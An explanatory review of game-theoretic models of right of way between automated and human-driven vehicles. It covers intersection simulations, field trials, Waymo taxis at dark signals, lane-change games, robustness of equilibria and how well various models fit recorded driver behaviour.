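The shared function can have more than one maximum, although Fang and colleagues state that it has only one and that this prevents deadlock. In the crossing game, both orders of passing maximize the function, and the paper's first proof allows for several maxima. The final version of the function also averages the weights of the two vehicles in each pair. As Hu and colleagues showed for unequal concern between vehicles, such averaging can leave a vehicle able to gain by changing its action.

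### Results in simulation

Fang and colleagues simulated an unsignalized intersection with about eight vehicles per run and 100 runs for each share of CAVs. They based the simulated human drivers on recordings from Shanghai and divided them into aggressive, normal and conservative types. A run succeeded if all vehicles cleared the intersection within 40 seconds without colliding. They also switched off the method's two adaptive parts, and compared the full method with the coalitional game that Hang and colleagues had designed for highway merging.

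| Share of CAVs | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, full method | 93% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Success, no updating of driver preferences | 90% | 91% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Success, no updating of Shapley weights | 89% | 90% | 86% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Success, neither | 79% | 87% | 88% | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| Collisions, full method | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
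| Collisions, coalitional game | 9% | 11% | 18% | 10% | 9% | 0% |

Switching off both parts lowered the success rate by almost 8 percentage points on average. The drop was largest, at 14 points, where human drivers were most common. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 100 runs.

The coalitional game provides the clearest evidence on commitment. There were no collisions when every vehicle was a CAV, but about one run in ten or more had a collision when human drivers took part. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the game's assumption that everyone will cooperate. One reason to trust the comparison is that Hang helped write both papers and had no obvious motive to make the older method look bad.

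When all vehicles were CAVs, all seven methods in the comparison avoided collisions, including those that use no game theory. When every vehicle follows the same program, the choice of model affects delay more than safety. The full method had the lowest average delay in this case, at 7.6 seconds.

Two assumptions make the task easier than it would be in real traffic. The program receives the position and speed of every vehicle, including human-driven ones, with no errors or lost messages. The simulated drivers also choose their actions by weighing payoffs, much as the method assumes they do.

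### Trials with physical cars

In the field tests, Fang and colleagues combined two or three real CAVs with virtual human-driven vehicles, five to twelve in all, at intersections and roundabouts on a test site. Safety drivers sat in the real cars. The paper describes individual runs but gives no success rates for these tests, so the percentages in the table apply only to the simulation.

In one run, software from an automated-driving company controlled two CAVs, and an experienced driver controlled a third car. All three accelerated for about 8 seconds, came close together and braked sharply. The human driver left first. The two CAVs stayed where they were until their safety drivers intervened, at about 24 and 35 seconds. Running the same software did not settle which of them should go first.

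The second run used the Tongji method and added three virtual vehicles. One ignored the plan and kept accelerating, so the program classified it as aggressive and told a CAV to slow down until the aggressive vehicle had passed. The human driver received a recommended speed by radio but did not have to follow it. The driver first considered accelerating, but decided to follow the recommendation after seeing several vehicles approaching fast. All the vehicles crossed without a deadlock. The runs differed in their traffic and in whether the human-driven car had a radio, so they demonstrate the method but do not measure how much better it is.

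The driver's decision fits a correlated equilibrium. The recommendation was not binding, but following it was in the driver's interest once the other vehicles were visibly moving as planned.

The US Federal Highway Administration's CARMA programme, which is unrelated to the karma scheme, includes a more centralized approach for stop-controlled intersections. Equipped cars report their position and plans to a roadside computer, which schedules when each may enter, so they don't have to guess which stopped first. The cars still control their own steering and brakes. Fang and colleagues credit CARMA with showing that cooperative decisions can significantly improve how CAVs perform in complex situations, but they cite no figures. The schedule binds only cars that obey it, so a human driver who enters out of turn still forces the others to brake.

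### Driverless taxis in a power cut

San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025 tested a large commonly owned fleet at junctions whose signals had failed. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledged that the cars sent so many requests at once that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion. The company suspended the service and had its cars pull over or return to their depots.

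Common ownership made that recall possible, and agreements between separate owners would not have cleared the cars from the streets so directly. Common ownership also meant that the whole fleet relied on the same remote staff, so cars that would normally have needed help at different times needed it together. Stopping was a safe default for a single car, but many cars stopped at once blocked other traffic.

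Other drivers had no agreement with the taxis and relied on the four-way-stop rule, which works if each driver expects the others to take their turn. When a taxi stayed at the line when its turn came, the drivers around it had to guess whether it was about to move, and they could not learn this from radio contact within the fleet. A clear signal on the outside of the taxi that it was waiting for instructions would have been more useful, because the other drivers could then have gone ahead without expecting it to start.

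## Can vehicles know each other's aims, and does knowing help?

Vehicle B can send its position and aims to vehicle A by radio, but A can check only the position. Crosato and colleagues similarly distinguish a road user's physical state, such as position and speed, from hidden variables such as intentions and preferences.

| Information | How another vehicle could check it | Reason to misstate it |
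|---|---|---|
| Position and speed | With its own camera or radar, once the sender is in view | Little, because the lie soon shows |
| Planned path | By watching whether the sender follows it | To make others yield |
| Desired speed | By watching the sender on an open road | Little, as long as it only decides the lane |
| Urgency of the trip | No direct way | To get priority or more compensation |
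| Tolerance of risk | By inspecting the software of an automated car; no direct way for a human driver | To seem dangerous, so that others keep clear |

Vehicles can share their desired speeds fairly safely. *FORESEE*, by Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, uses V2X data to sort vehicles into lanes by desired speed. A vehicle that exaggerated its desired speed would end up among faster traffic, which it has no reason to want.

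Urgency is hard to know because the car has no information about it unless the passenger enters it, and the passenger may lie. A human driver's risk tolerance is harder still to know, since few people could state theirs as a number. An automated car's risk tolerance follows from the weights in its cost function, which the manufacturer could publish. Two taxis running the same published software can therefore know each other's driving style without knowing whether either passenger is late.

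### The value of knowing at a crossing

Suppose A has priority, and the vehicle that yields loses the equivalent of 4 seconds, or 20 if it carries a late passenger, as one vehicle in ten does. If B always yields, the average loss is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 seconds. If the vehicle with less to lose always yielded, the average would be at least 4 seconds, so knowing B's urgency saves an average of at most 1.6 seconds per encounter.

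If vehicle A is selfish, it will go first whether or not vehicle B is late, so knowing B's urgency helps little unless A cares about B's delay or can receive an enforceable payment for yielding.

A would use information about B's attention. *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* (2024) includes attention in a lane-change game where communication updates the vehicles' beliefs. At the crossing, if one driver in ten is inattentive and A cannot tell which, A yields to everyone and loses 4 seconds each time. If A could tell, it would yield only to the inattentive drivers and lose 0.4 seconds on average. A would gain this time at the expense of the attentive drivers, who would then wait for A, so the total delay would still be 4 seconds per encounter.

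A person deciding alone never does worse on average with free, accurate information, since they can ignore it. In a game, such information can hurt a player, because the other players may know the player has it and change what they do.

### Lane changes with and without a connection

Talebpour, Mahmassani and Hamdar compared games with complete and incomplete information in *Modeling Lane-Changing Behavior in a Connected Environment* (2015). The players are a driver who wants to change lanes and the driver behind in the target lane. With a radio connection, the game has complete information. Without one, the driver behind does not know whether the other driver has to change lanes, for instance to reach an exit, or merely prefers to. The model represents this uncertainty using Harsanyi's method, in which a chance move at the start of the game determines which is the case.

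They fitted a simplified version to NGSIM, a set of vehicle paths that cameras recorded on American roads, by adjusting the parameters until simulated statistics matched the recorded ones. The model could predict lane changes, with some limitations, and its simulations were more realistic than those of a basic model in which drivers accept any gap above a threshold. However, the highway recordings date from 2005 and the drivers had no radio link, so the data could test the model only for unconnected vehicles, and the effect of a connection remained an assumption.

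Later work used driving simulators to observe connected drivers. *Modeling Discretionary Lane Changing Decisions for Connected Vehicles Based on Fuzzy Logic* found that drivers accepted smaller gaps when changing lanes if vehicles exchanged messages. In an Australian simulator, connected drivers tended to make room after a lane-change request, while unconnected drivers tended to accelerate. Ali, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *A game theory-based approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour*, modelled mandatory lane changes in a connected environment as a game. In these studies, the connection mainly provides real-time information about surrounding traffic. The studies show that better information about movements and requests changes behaviour, but they don't isolate the effect of knowing another driver's preferences.

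In *Impact of Sharing Driving Attitude Information*, Liu, Masoud and Zhu use simulation to isolate the effect of vehicles knowing each other's aims. They model a lane change as a Stackelberg game in which the vehicle changing lanes is the leader and the vehicle behind it in the target lane is the follower. Each vehicle has an aggressiveness q between −3 and 3. A higher q means a shorter desired time gap, down to 1 second instead of 3, and more weight on keeping others from cutting in ahead. This weight is 1/(1 + e^(−q)), so it rises from about 5% at q = −3 to about 95% at q = 3.

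Both vehicles replan every 0.7 seconds, each using its own belief about the other's aggressiveness. Liu and colleagues ran all 49 pairings of seven aggressiveness levels, once for a change from a 60 km/h lane to a 40 km/h lane and once for a change from a 60 km/h lane to an 80 km/h lane. In the table, "leader" is the vehicle changing lanes, and the results are for both vehicles together.

| What the vehicles believe | From 60 to 40 km/h | From 60 to 80 km/h |
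|---|---|---|
| Both know the truth | Highest fuel use | No best or worst result |
| Leader assumes the follower is as aggressive as possible | Best fuel use, comfort and distance; fewest lane changes | Largest distance; worst fuel use and comfort |
| Leader assumes the follower is as cautious as possible | Most lane changes; smallest distance | Most lane changes; smallest distance |
| Follower assumes the leader is as aggressive as possible | Worst comfort | No best or worst result |
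| Follower assumes the leader is as cautious as possible | No best or worst result | Best fuel use and comfort; fewest lane changes |

Mutual knowledge did not give the best result on any measure, either for one vehicle or for the pair. This evidence that ignorance helps is weaker than it seems. In the change to the slower lane, only the case with the most pessimistic leader differed significantly from the rest, and it did well because the leader usually stayed in its lane. This saves fuel and keeps cars apart, but the measures of fuel, comfort and distance leave out what a driver loses by missing an exit.

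The comparison also leaves out the Bayesian case, in which a vehicle estimates the other's aggressiveness, as in Deng's lane-change game. In the comparison, a vehicle that doesn't know the other's true aggressiveness assumes an extreme value with no uncertainty, and that value is usually wrong.

In the simplified version of the model, without safety limits, the leader often seems to need only a rough idea of how aggressive the follower is. If the follower is aggressive enough to close up behind a vehicle that has changed lanes, the leader's best decision doesn't depend on the follower's exact level of aggressiveness. With the simulation's parameters, this applies at levels 2 and 3. For cautious followers, the exact level can matter because it determines the gap they leave.

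### A deer that only one car can see

In 2022, Vicini, Albut and colleagues analysed what one car's information is worth to another in *Decision Making via Game Theory for Autonomous Vehicles*. Two automated cars drive side by side when a deer appears in front of the left car. Each car can stay in its lane or swerve right, which would take the left car into the right car's lane and the right car off the road. A car gets 0 for driving on, −1 for leaving the road, −2 for hitting the deer and −3 for hitting the other car. The example assumes that the deer is equally likely to stay in the left lane, move to the right lane or leave the road.

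In the first case, neither car can tell what the deer will do. If both stay in their lanes, which is an equilibrium, each hits the deer a third of the time and gets an average payoff of −2/3. In another equilibrium, both swerve, and the left car gets −2/3 and the right car −1. With Vicini and colleagues' numbers, the right car does better to stay if the left car stays, so swerving is not its dominant strategy, although they describe it as one.

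In the next case, the left car can see which way the deer is going, and the right car cannot but knows that the left car can. The paper lists three pure equilibria. In two of them, the right car always swerves off the road, so the left car has room to avoid the deer and gets 0, while the right car gets −1. In the third, both always stay, and each gets −2/3, as before. The left car's better view therefore never helps the right car, and it can hurt the right car if it leads the two from the third equilibrium to one of the others.

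Vicini and colleagues conclude that cars need to communicate explicitly. They do not calculate the benefit, but it can be calculated from their payoffs. If the left car shares what it sees, the right car can leave the road when the deer comes its way and drive on when the deer runs off.

| Who knows where the deer is going | If the right car won't make room (left, right) | If the right car makes room (left, right) |
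|---|---|---|
| Neither car | −0.67, −0.67 | −0.67, −1 |
| Left car only | −0.67, −0.67 | 0, −1 |
| Both cars | −0.67, −0.33 | 0, −0.67 |

In the last row, "making room" refers to the case where the deer stays in the left lane. Sharing raises the right car's payoff by a third of a point without lowering the left car's.

The left car may still have a reason to lie. If the deer stays put and the right car would not make room, the left car can claim that the deer is moving right. The right car then leaves the road, and the left car gets 0 instead of −2. A camera on the right car could expose this lie, though perhaps too late.

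### Planning with the wrong payoffs

A planner that cannot know the other drivers' payoffs has to estimate them, and an error need not change the result. Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, calculated how large an error an equilibrium can withstand. Let a* be an equilibrium of the estimated game and Ĵᵢ vehicle i's estimated cost. The robustness margin is

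μ = ½ · minᵢ min_b [Ĵᵢ(b) − Ĵᵢ(a*)],

where b runs over the outcomes that vehicle i could reach by changing its own choice alone. If every estimated cost is within μ of the true one, a* is also an equilibrium of the true game. The factor of one half is there because the cost of a* may be too low in the estimate while the cost of b is too high.

One equilibrium of the crossing game is for A to go and B to yield. A would lose 6 seconds by yielding instead, and B would lose 96 by going. This remains an equilibrium as long as no payoff is off by more than 3 seconds, which is half the smaller loss.

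This limit comes from A's payoffs, which A knows. If A can be wrong only about B, the limit is instead half of 96, or 48 seconds. Suppose B has a late passenger and A doesn't know. A then underestimates B's loss by 16 seconds if B yields while A goes, and by 24 seconds if both yield. Both errors are well below 48 seconds, so the equilibrium remains.

The guarantee holds only if the vehicles have a finite list of options, the planner knows that list, and the error stays within the margin for every outcome. It also concerns only whether a set of choices remains an equilibrium. The opposite order of passing is an equilibrium too, and the margin doesn't determine which one B expects. The guarantee doesn't cover a driver who is looking at a phone and isn't choosing by payoffs.

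If the error exceeds the margin, a weaker result applies. No vehicle can save more than ε by changing its choice alone, where

ε ≤ maxᵢ 2D/√hᵢ and D² = Σᵢ hᵢ Σₐ (Jᵢ(a) − Ĵᵢ(a))².

Here hᵢ is the number of options available to vehicle i, Jᵢ is its true cost, and the inner sum runs over all outcomes. For the unnoticed late passenger, this bound is about 58 seconds, although neither vehicle can save anything. The bound is too loose to help much in deciding whether to enter a crossing.

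Liu and colleagues also point out that fewer options give a larger margin. A game in which cars choose among four accelerations is more robust than one with seven in the same range, because neighbouring options differ more in cost. They infer that game theory may be more reliable at predicting whether a driver will yield than how hard the driver will brake. This matches how people drive, but part of the gain comes from leaving out options that a real driver can still choose.

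Their simulation has three cars starting in the same lane of a two-lane highway, with one catching up with a slower car. The penalties are 1 for a lane change, 4 for each time step of predicted conflict, and a further 1 to encourage cars to respect priority. The priority term affects the cars unequally, so the game is not a potential game. The program replaces it with the nearest potential game, which took 0.05 seconds on average. Both games have the same two equilibria, one in which the faster car changes lanes and one in which the slower car does. The potential is lowest when the faster car changes lanes, as the priority rule requires.

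The replacement changed the costs by at most 0.125, well within the margin of 0.5. But this error came from simplifying the game. The simulation did not include a driver whose preferences the planner had misjudged, so it did not test how large the errors from such misjudgments are in traffic. The margin is also only half the cost of one lane change.

### When being known does harm

A vehicle can lose by letting others learn how it drives. Suppose A has legal priority at the crossing. B expects A to go, so B yields and loses 4 seconds. If B learns that A is an automated car that brakes for anyone, B goes and A brakes. The total loss is still 4 seconds, but A now bears it despite having priority.

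B could not exploit A's caution while it could not tell A from other cars. Suppose a share h of cars brake for anyone and the rest insist on their priority. B loses 4 seconds by yielding and an average of 100(1 − h) by going, so it goes only if more than 96% of cars are like A. A few cautious cars among many ordinary ones are therefore protected, because B expects most cars to insist on their priority. A visible sensor or label that identifies the cautious cars removes this protection.

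Disclosure may still be good for traffic as a whole. If B has a late passenger, the total loss falls by 16 seconds when B takes advantage of A's caution. But A gets nothing in return, and B would do the same even if its passenger were not late.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites Adam Millard-Ball's prediction that other road users would widely exploit automated cars that always yield, because taking the gap would always be their best choice.

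### Do drivers take advantage of automated cars?

Alhuraish and colleagues looked for this behaviour in 25,906 short highway and arterial-road scenes that Waymo's cars recorded. They compared drivers who cut in ahead of the Waymo car with drivers who cut in ahead of other nearby vehicles.

| Measure | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap to the car behind | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
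| Median gap, target car at 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps below 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps below 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers typically left about 2 metres less space in front of the Waymo car, and the difference persisted when the researchers compared cars at similar speeds. The smallest gaps, below 5 metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo car, which does not fit the idea that drivers simply take whatever space they can.

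Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gaps. Drivers may exploit a car they know won't contest the gap, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably and so judge a smaller gap to be safe. The researchers see the larger speed difference as support for exploitation. But a driver who is faster than the car behind is pulling away from it and needs less room, so the speed difference could explain the smaller gaps without exploitation. The cars were getting closer at the moment of entry in only 61 of the 706 cases.

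The measurements also conflict with the paper's definitions, under which the smallest distance during the lane change cannot exceed the gap at entry. For the Waymo car, the median smallest distance is 12.1 metres, more than the median gap at entry, so the exact figures need checking.

The researchers argue that both explanations have the same implications for engineers, and recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 metres. But the buffer's long-term effects could depend on which explanation is right. If drivers are exploiting the car's caution, a larger buffer gives them more room to cut in and may encourage more of them to do it.

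Earlier experiments suggest the same. Alhuraish and colleagues describe a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with an automated car. Soni and colleagues thought participants were exploiting the car's defensive driving. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes other field experiments in which drivers responded differently to automated cars only when they could recognize them. This suggests that, as in the crossing example, drivers' beliefs about the car matter more than small differences in how it moves. The same paper cites an analysis of recorded traffic in which people kept shorter and steadier distances behind automated cars. They may follow closely because they trust the cars to brake smoothly, and doing so doesn't take anyone's right of way.

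Some people become more careful instead. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants who noticed that some cars behaved differently split almost evenly in their responses. One group kept a larger distance or waited for the other car to act first, especially if its driving seemed reckless. One participant complained that the automated cars would "slow down, skid and crash".

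These results are compatible, because drivers have a reason to take the gap in front of a car they consider predictable and harmless, and a reason to stay away from one that seems erratic. The evidence that drivers drive closer to automated cars is fairly consistent, but there is less evidence that they deliberately take priority from them. Most of the evidence concerns following distances and lane changes, where a driver can gain from a smaller gap without breaking a priority rule. A direct test would compare how often drivers enter a crossing out of turn in front of the same automated car with and without visible signs of automation.

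## Which models fit recorded human driving?

Automated cars could settle right of way among themselves through an auction or a binding joint plan, but the human drivers around them would not have agreed to either. Crosato and colleagues consider fully automated traffic unlikely in the near future, so a car's planner needs a model of how people behave. The car uses this model to predict what people around it will do and to drive much as they expect, since unexpected behavior such as an unnecessary stop at an intersection can cause a rear-end crash. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, note that much is still unknown about how people interact in traffic.

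The best rule for automated cars may therefore describe human drivers poorly. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, the coalitional game caused no collisions when all the cars were automated, but many when human drivers took part.

### One model with three versions

Two published models usually differ both in their payoffs and in how they solve the game, so a comparison between them cannot isolate either. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, avoided this problem by running a single model in three versions. In all of them, a driver has costs for departing from a preferred speed, leaving the lane, accelerating or braking hard, and coming close to other vehicles. The versions differ in how the drivers' plans depend on each other:

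- In the equilibrium version, each driver minimizes their own cost, and the solver works out all the plans together as a Nash equilibrium.
- In the joint version, the drivers minimize the sum of their costs.
- In the independent version, each driver minimizes their own cost against a fixed prediction, in which the other vehicles head for their destinations and ignore everyone else.

The paper calls the joint version "cooperative", although it has no coalitions.

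The data come from video of four intersections in Washington, D.C., during the evening rush hour. Khakpour and colleagues fitted each version separately to each of 819 vehicles, adjusting ten parameters, such as preferred speed and reaction delay, until the simulated path matched the recorded one as closely as possible. The mean position error was 1.00 m for the equilibrium version and 1.03 and 1.05 m for the other two. With ten adjustable parameters per vehicle, any of the versions can reproduce a known path, so this result gives little reason to prefer one over another.

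As a harder test, Khakpour and colleagues divided the recorded cases into ten parts and predicted each part using average parameters from the other nine. The models received each vehicle's starting position, speed and route, but not its final position. The researchers also tested SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with rule-based drivers, and a learned model that infers one set of driving preferences from all the recordings. In the table, a "partner" is a vehicle ahead or on a conflicting path that comes within 20 m.

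| Mean position error | All 819 vehicles | 521 with a partner | 298 without a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 7.45 m | 7.62 m | 7.16 m |
| Joint | 7.77 m | 8.04 m | 7.31 m |
| Independent | 7.78 m | 8.09 m | 7.23 m |
| Learned preferences | 8.38 m | 8.55 m | 8.10 m |
| SUMO | 11.06 m | 10.68 m | 11.72 m |

The equilibrium version was about 4% more accurate than the joint and independent ones, and 5–6% more accurate for vehicles with a partner. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own aims. The larger advantage for vehicles with a partner supports this conclusion, because the way the plans depend on each other should matter much only for those vehicles. However, the equilibrium version was also 0.15 m more accurate than the joint one for vehicles without a partner, so part of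 its advantage may have another cause.

The errors are also large compared with the differences between the models. At the average recorded speed of about 3.2 m/s, an error of 7.45 m is more than two seconds of driving, which is often enough to change who goes first. About 90% of the squared error lies along the vehicle's path, so the errors are mostly in timing. They arise partly because the recordings do not include the state of the traffic lights. Only 116 of the 819 vehicles were at the intersection without signals, where drivers have to settle right of way themselves.

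The ranking changed when the models also received each vehicle's end point, but not its arrival time. On 96 vehicles that Khakpour and colleagues had excluded from calibration, the mean error was 4.09 m for the joint version, 4.33 m for the equilibrium version and 4.41 m for the independent one. None of these differences was statistically significant. A known end point determines most of a vehicle's motion, so the models' predictions differ less. The evidence for selfish anticipation thus comes from cases where the destination is uncertain, as it normally is on the road.

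When given the end point, the equilibrium version reproduced the passing order in seven of the eight held-out pairs in which one vehicle waited for a gap. This is the study's most direct evidence on right of way, but eight pairs are too few to compare the versions.

The solutions were close to true equilibria. In the runs where the solver converged, 93–94% of drivers could not lower their own cost by more than 1% by changing only their own plan. Finding the solutions took an average of 0.4 seconds for one vehicle, 1.9 for two, 5.2 for three and 10.4 for four. The predictions covered 8.4 seconds on average, so the method keeps up with real time for up to three vehicles but not for four. A car that has to replan several times a second would need a much faster program. Khakpour and colleagues designed theirs for traffic simulation, and they use the equilibrium to compute how conflicts end, without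 claiming that drivers solve games.

### Too few close encounters

The recordings hardly constrain the model's conflict weight, which determines how strongly a driver avoids vehicles on crossing paths, even though it should matter greatly at an intersection. For 71% of the tested vehicles that had a crossing partner, changing the weight within a hundredfold range made no noticeable difference to the fit. The conflict term mainly affects vehicles whose predicted positions come within about 3 metres of each other, but the typical predicted separation in the recordings was 9–13 metres.

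Khakpour and colleagues tested the weight in tighter conflicts by simulating 93 encounters in which two vehicles would reach the same point within 2 seconds of each other. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 reduced the share of encounters that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. Adding a much larger penalty for contact and a higher weight on smooth steering eliminated collisions. Models that fit ordinary traffic almost equally well can therefore behave very differently in tighter conflicts.

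The researchers recommend setting the conflict and steering weights from safety and comfort targets instead of estimating them. This also reduced the equilibrium version's cross-validated error from 7.45 m to 7.29 m. The 0.16 m reduction is about half the equilibrium version's advantage over the other versions.

The calibration also gives some support to models with driver types. When Khakpour and colleagues gave all drivers in a group the same average parameters, the simulation reproduced 81% of the recorded spread in mean speeds. Drawing each driver's parameters from those of a real driver in the group raised this to 92%. So people do drive differently, but this doesn't show whether they form beliefs about each other's type, as players do in a Bayesian game.

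### Which vehicle changes speed first

In a basic Nash model, vehicles choose at the same time, while in a Stackelberg model one chooses first and the other responds. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, looked for both patterns in 11,879 encounters from six sets of recordings. They compared each vehicle's speed with the speed it would have had if it had simply followed its lane to its destination. They counted a vehicle as changing its behaviour if the two speeds differed by more than 0.3 m/s for at least 0.4 seconds. They called an encounter concurrent if all the changes fell within 0.4 seconds of each other, and sequential if the changes were further apart.

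Concurrent changes made up 34–59% of cases and sequential ones 34–55%, depending on the recordings and the type of encounter. The table gives the results for vehicles on crossing or opposing paths, the encounters closest to right-of-way decisions. The sixth set, from German motorways, contains no such encounters.

| Recordings | Encounters | Concurrent | Sequential | Only one vehicle changes | Sequential cases with a stable order |
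|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 436 | 44% | 49% | 7% | 87% |
| inD (German intersections) | 121 | 46% | 50% | 3% | 85% |
| rounD (German roundabouts) | 906 | 34% | 53% | 13% | 96% |
| Waymo | 491 | 52% | 41% | 6% | 83% |
| nuPlan | 316 | 55% | 34% | 11% | 89% |

Li and colleagues conclude that no single game structure describes all traffic, and that simultaneous and leader–follower models suit different encounters. The high share of stable orders supports leader–follower models where changes are sequential. But the definition of a stable order is generous because it allows one reversal.

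The study also found that the second vehicle measurably responded to the first in about 41% of the pairs it could assess, averaged over the six sets of recordings. In the other 59%, the second vehicle began to change its speed before the first one did. The calculation leaves out pairs in which the second vehicle never responded, so the response rate across all pairs is lower than 41%.

About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is very fast for a human driver. Khakpour and colleagues estimated a median delay of 1.31 seconds for interacting drivers, although their recordings only partly determine this figure. In many of the quick cases, both drivers may therefore have been making changes they had already planned, or reacting to the same event.

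The timing of drivers' actions is not enough to determine what they knew. In game theory, moves are simultaneous if neither player knows the other's choice when making its own, regardless of when they act. Suppose driver A speeds up and driver B brakes at the same instant. They may have seen each other several seconds earlier and both applied the priority-to-the-right rule, or they may both have guessed and happened to make compatible choices. If B brakes a second after A speeds up, B may be responding to A or slowing for a cyclist.

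Timing also does not show what drivers wanted. Driver B may brake because they expect driver A to go, because they care about A's delay or because they have time to spare, and the speed record can look the same in each case. Li and colleagues similarly warn that their measurements do not establish what drivers knew, what they preferred or how they decided.

### Do road users play equilibrium strategies?

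People can pursue their own aims without playing an equilibrium. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested this by linking a driving simulator to a room-sized pedestrian simulator. Thirty-two driver-pedestrian pairs met 40 times at zebra crossings and unmarked crossing places. The researchers asked both people in each pair to imagine they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe.

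Kalantari and colleagues adapted one set of payoffs from an earlier model by Wu and colleagues, wrote an alternative set, and solved each in two ways. They used the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which both sides randomize, and a behavioural model in which each person's preference for going or waiting builds up gradually, depending on what they think the other is inclined to do. With the same payoffs, the behavioural model fitted better. Its best version had an error 70% lower at zebra crossings and 67% lower at unmarked ones than a baseline that used the Nash solution. The baseline also used different payoffs, so these figures overstate the effect of the solution method. A statistical formula that didn't use game theory, based on the car's arrival time and the pedestrian's waiting time, came second overall.

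Kalantari and colleagues conclude that road users can't be expected to follow the Nash equilibrium. Their experiment supports this only for the mixed equilibrium, the only one they tested. They identify a defect in that equilibrium, which is that each player's strategy depends only on the other player's payoffs. In the crossing game, for example, B's late passenger raises A's probability of going but leaves B's unchanged.

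A pure equilibrium fits behaviour at the zebra crossings better. British rules give the pedestrian priority there, which selects the equilibrium where the pedestrian goes and the driver waits. Nine of the 32 pedestrians crossed first every time, and all 32 did when the car was more than 3 seconds away. Behaviour varied more at the unmarked places, where three pedestrians never crossed first.

A mixed equilibrium can also fit well if people have several chances to decide. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) used a model in which a pedestrian and a vehicle repeatedly choose between moving slowly and moving fast as they approach the same point. In equilibrium, each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer. Twenty-seven people each crossed the path of a real automated vehicle 20 times, and the model closely matched how much more often they yielded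 as they got closer.

However, the best fit required a collision to count as a loss of only 3 seconds, whereas the vehicle's own controller assumed 100. If a collision lost only 3 in the crossing game, both vehicles would always go, because yielding loses 4. The pedestrians were also in little danger, since the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s and a person on board could stop it immediately. The operator did so three times, and the pedestrians involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose. Soni and Fox suggest that the low figure may partly reflect the discomfort of having a vehicle close by. They tested different collision losses but no other kind of model, so the good fit doesn't show that people randomize as the theory requires.

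### Older tests of mistakes and limited reasoning

Two older studies from the University of Waterloo in Canada tested such ideas on recorded drivers. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, compared 25 models using drone recordings of a busy intersection with signals. Some were level-k models, in which drivers think only a limited number of steps ahead. Others assumed that drivers aim for a pure Nash equilibrium but make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In these models, the probability of an action a is proportional to

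e^(−λL(a)),

where L(a) is the payoff the driver loses by choosing a instead of the equilibrium action, and λ measures the driver's precision. If λ is zero, the driver chooses at random.

In the crossing game, suppose a rule gives A priority over B, and λ is 0.5 per second. A would lose 6 seconds by yielding, so it yields needlessly about 5% of the time. B would lose 96 seconds by going, so it almost never does. The model therefore predicts some awkward stops but few crashes, which fits ordinary traffic. It doesn't cover inattentive drivers, whose mistakes don't become rarer as the danger grows.

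The equilibrium models that allow for drivers' mistakes generally fitted the recordings better than the level-k models, and were better at predicting decisions not used to estimate the parameters. The one exception was the equilibrium model in which each driver imagined only one possible path for every other vehicle, which made the worst predictions of all 25 models. The driver's situation, such as the state of the signal, affected the fit more than the choice of model did, so Sarkar and Czarnecki recommend choosing a model according to the circumstances.

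In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) gave drivers at the lowest level of the level-k model a more realistic rule. An accommodating driver waits if there is a safe enough way to do so, and otherwise proceeds. The researchers tested the model on 1,678 turns across other traffic in Canada and Germany.

| Model | Turns matched, by place and direction of turn |
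|---|---|
| Accommodating habit | 82–92% |
| Equilibrium in which any safe enough action will do | 53–90% |
| Level 1, responding to drivers with simple habits | 51–65% |
| Earlier level-k models with mistakes | 18–44% |

The simplest model comes out best, probably because turning drivers usually have to give way and mostly do so. For most of the models, Sarkar and colleagues counted a match if any level of concern for safety could reproduce what the drivers did, and they could choose a new level for each encounter, so the percentages don't show how well the models predict behaviour. The equilibrium model matched only if drivers were assumed to have almost no concern for safety. The accommodating habit and its opposite, proceeding whenever that is safe enough, together matched every turn, but a model that can switch freely between waiting and proceeding is almost certain to do so.

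### Adding concern for others

In *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Schwarting and colleagues used human drivers' movements to estimate their social value orientation, the weight a driver gives to other people's outcomes. They reported that including this weight in a Nash model reduced errors in predicting human trajectories by 25%. They tested the method on recorded highway driving from the NGSIM dataset and in simulation.

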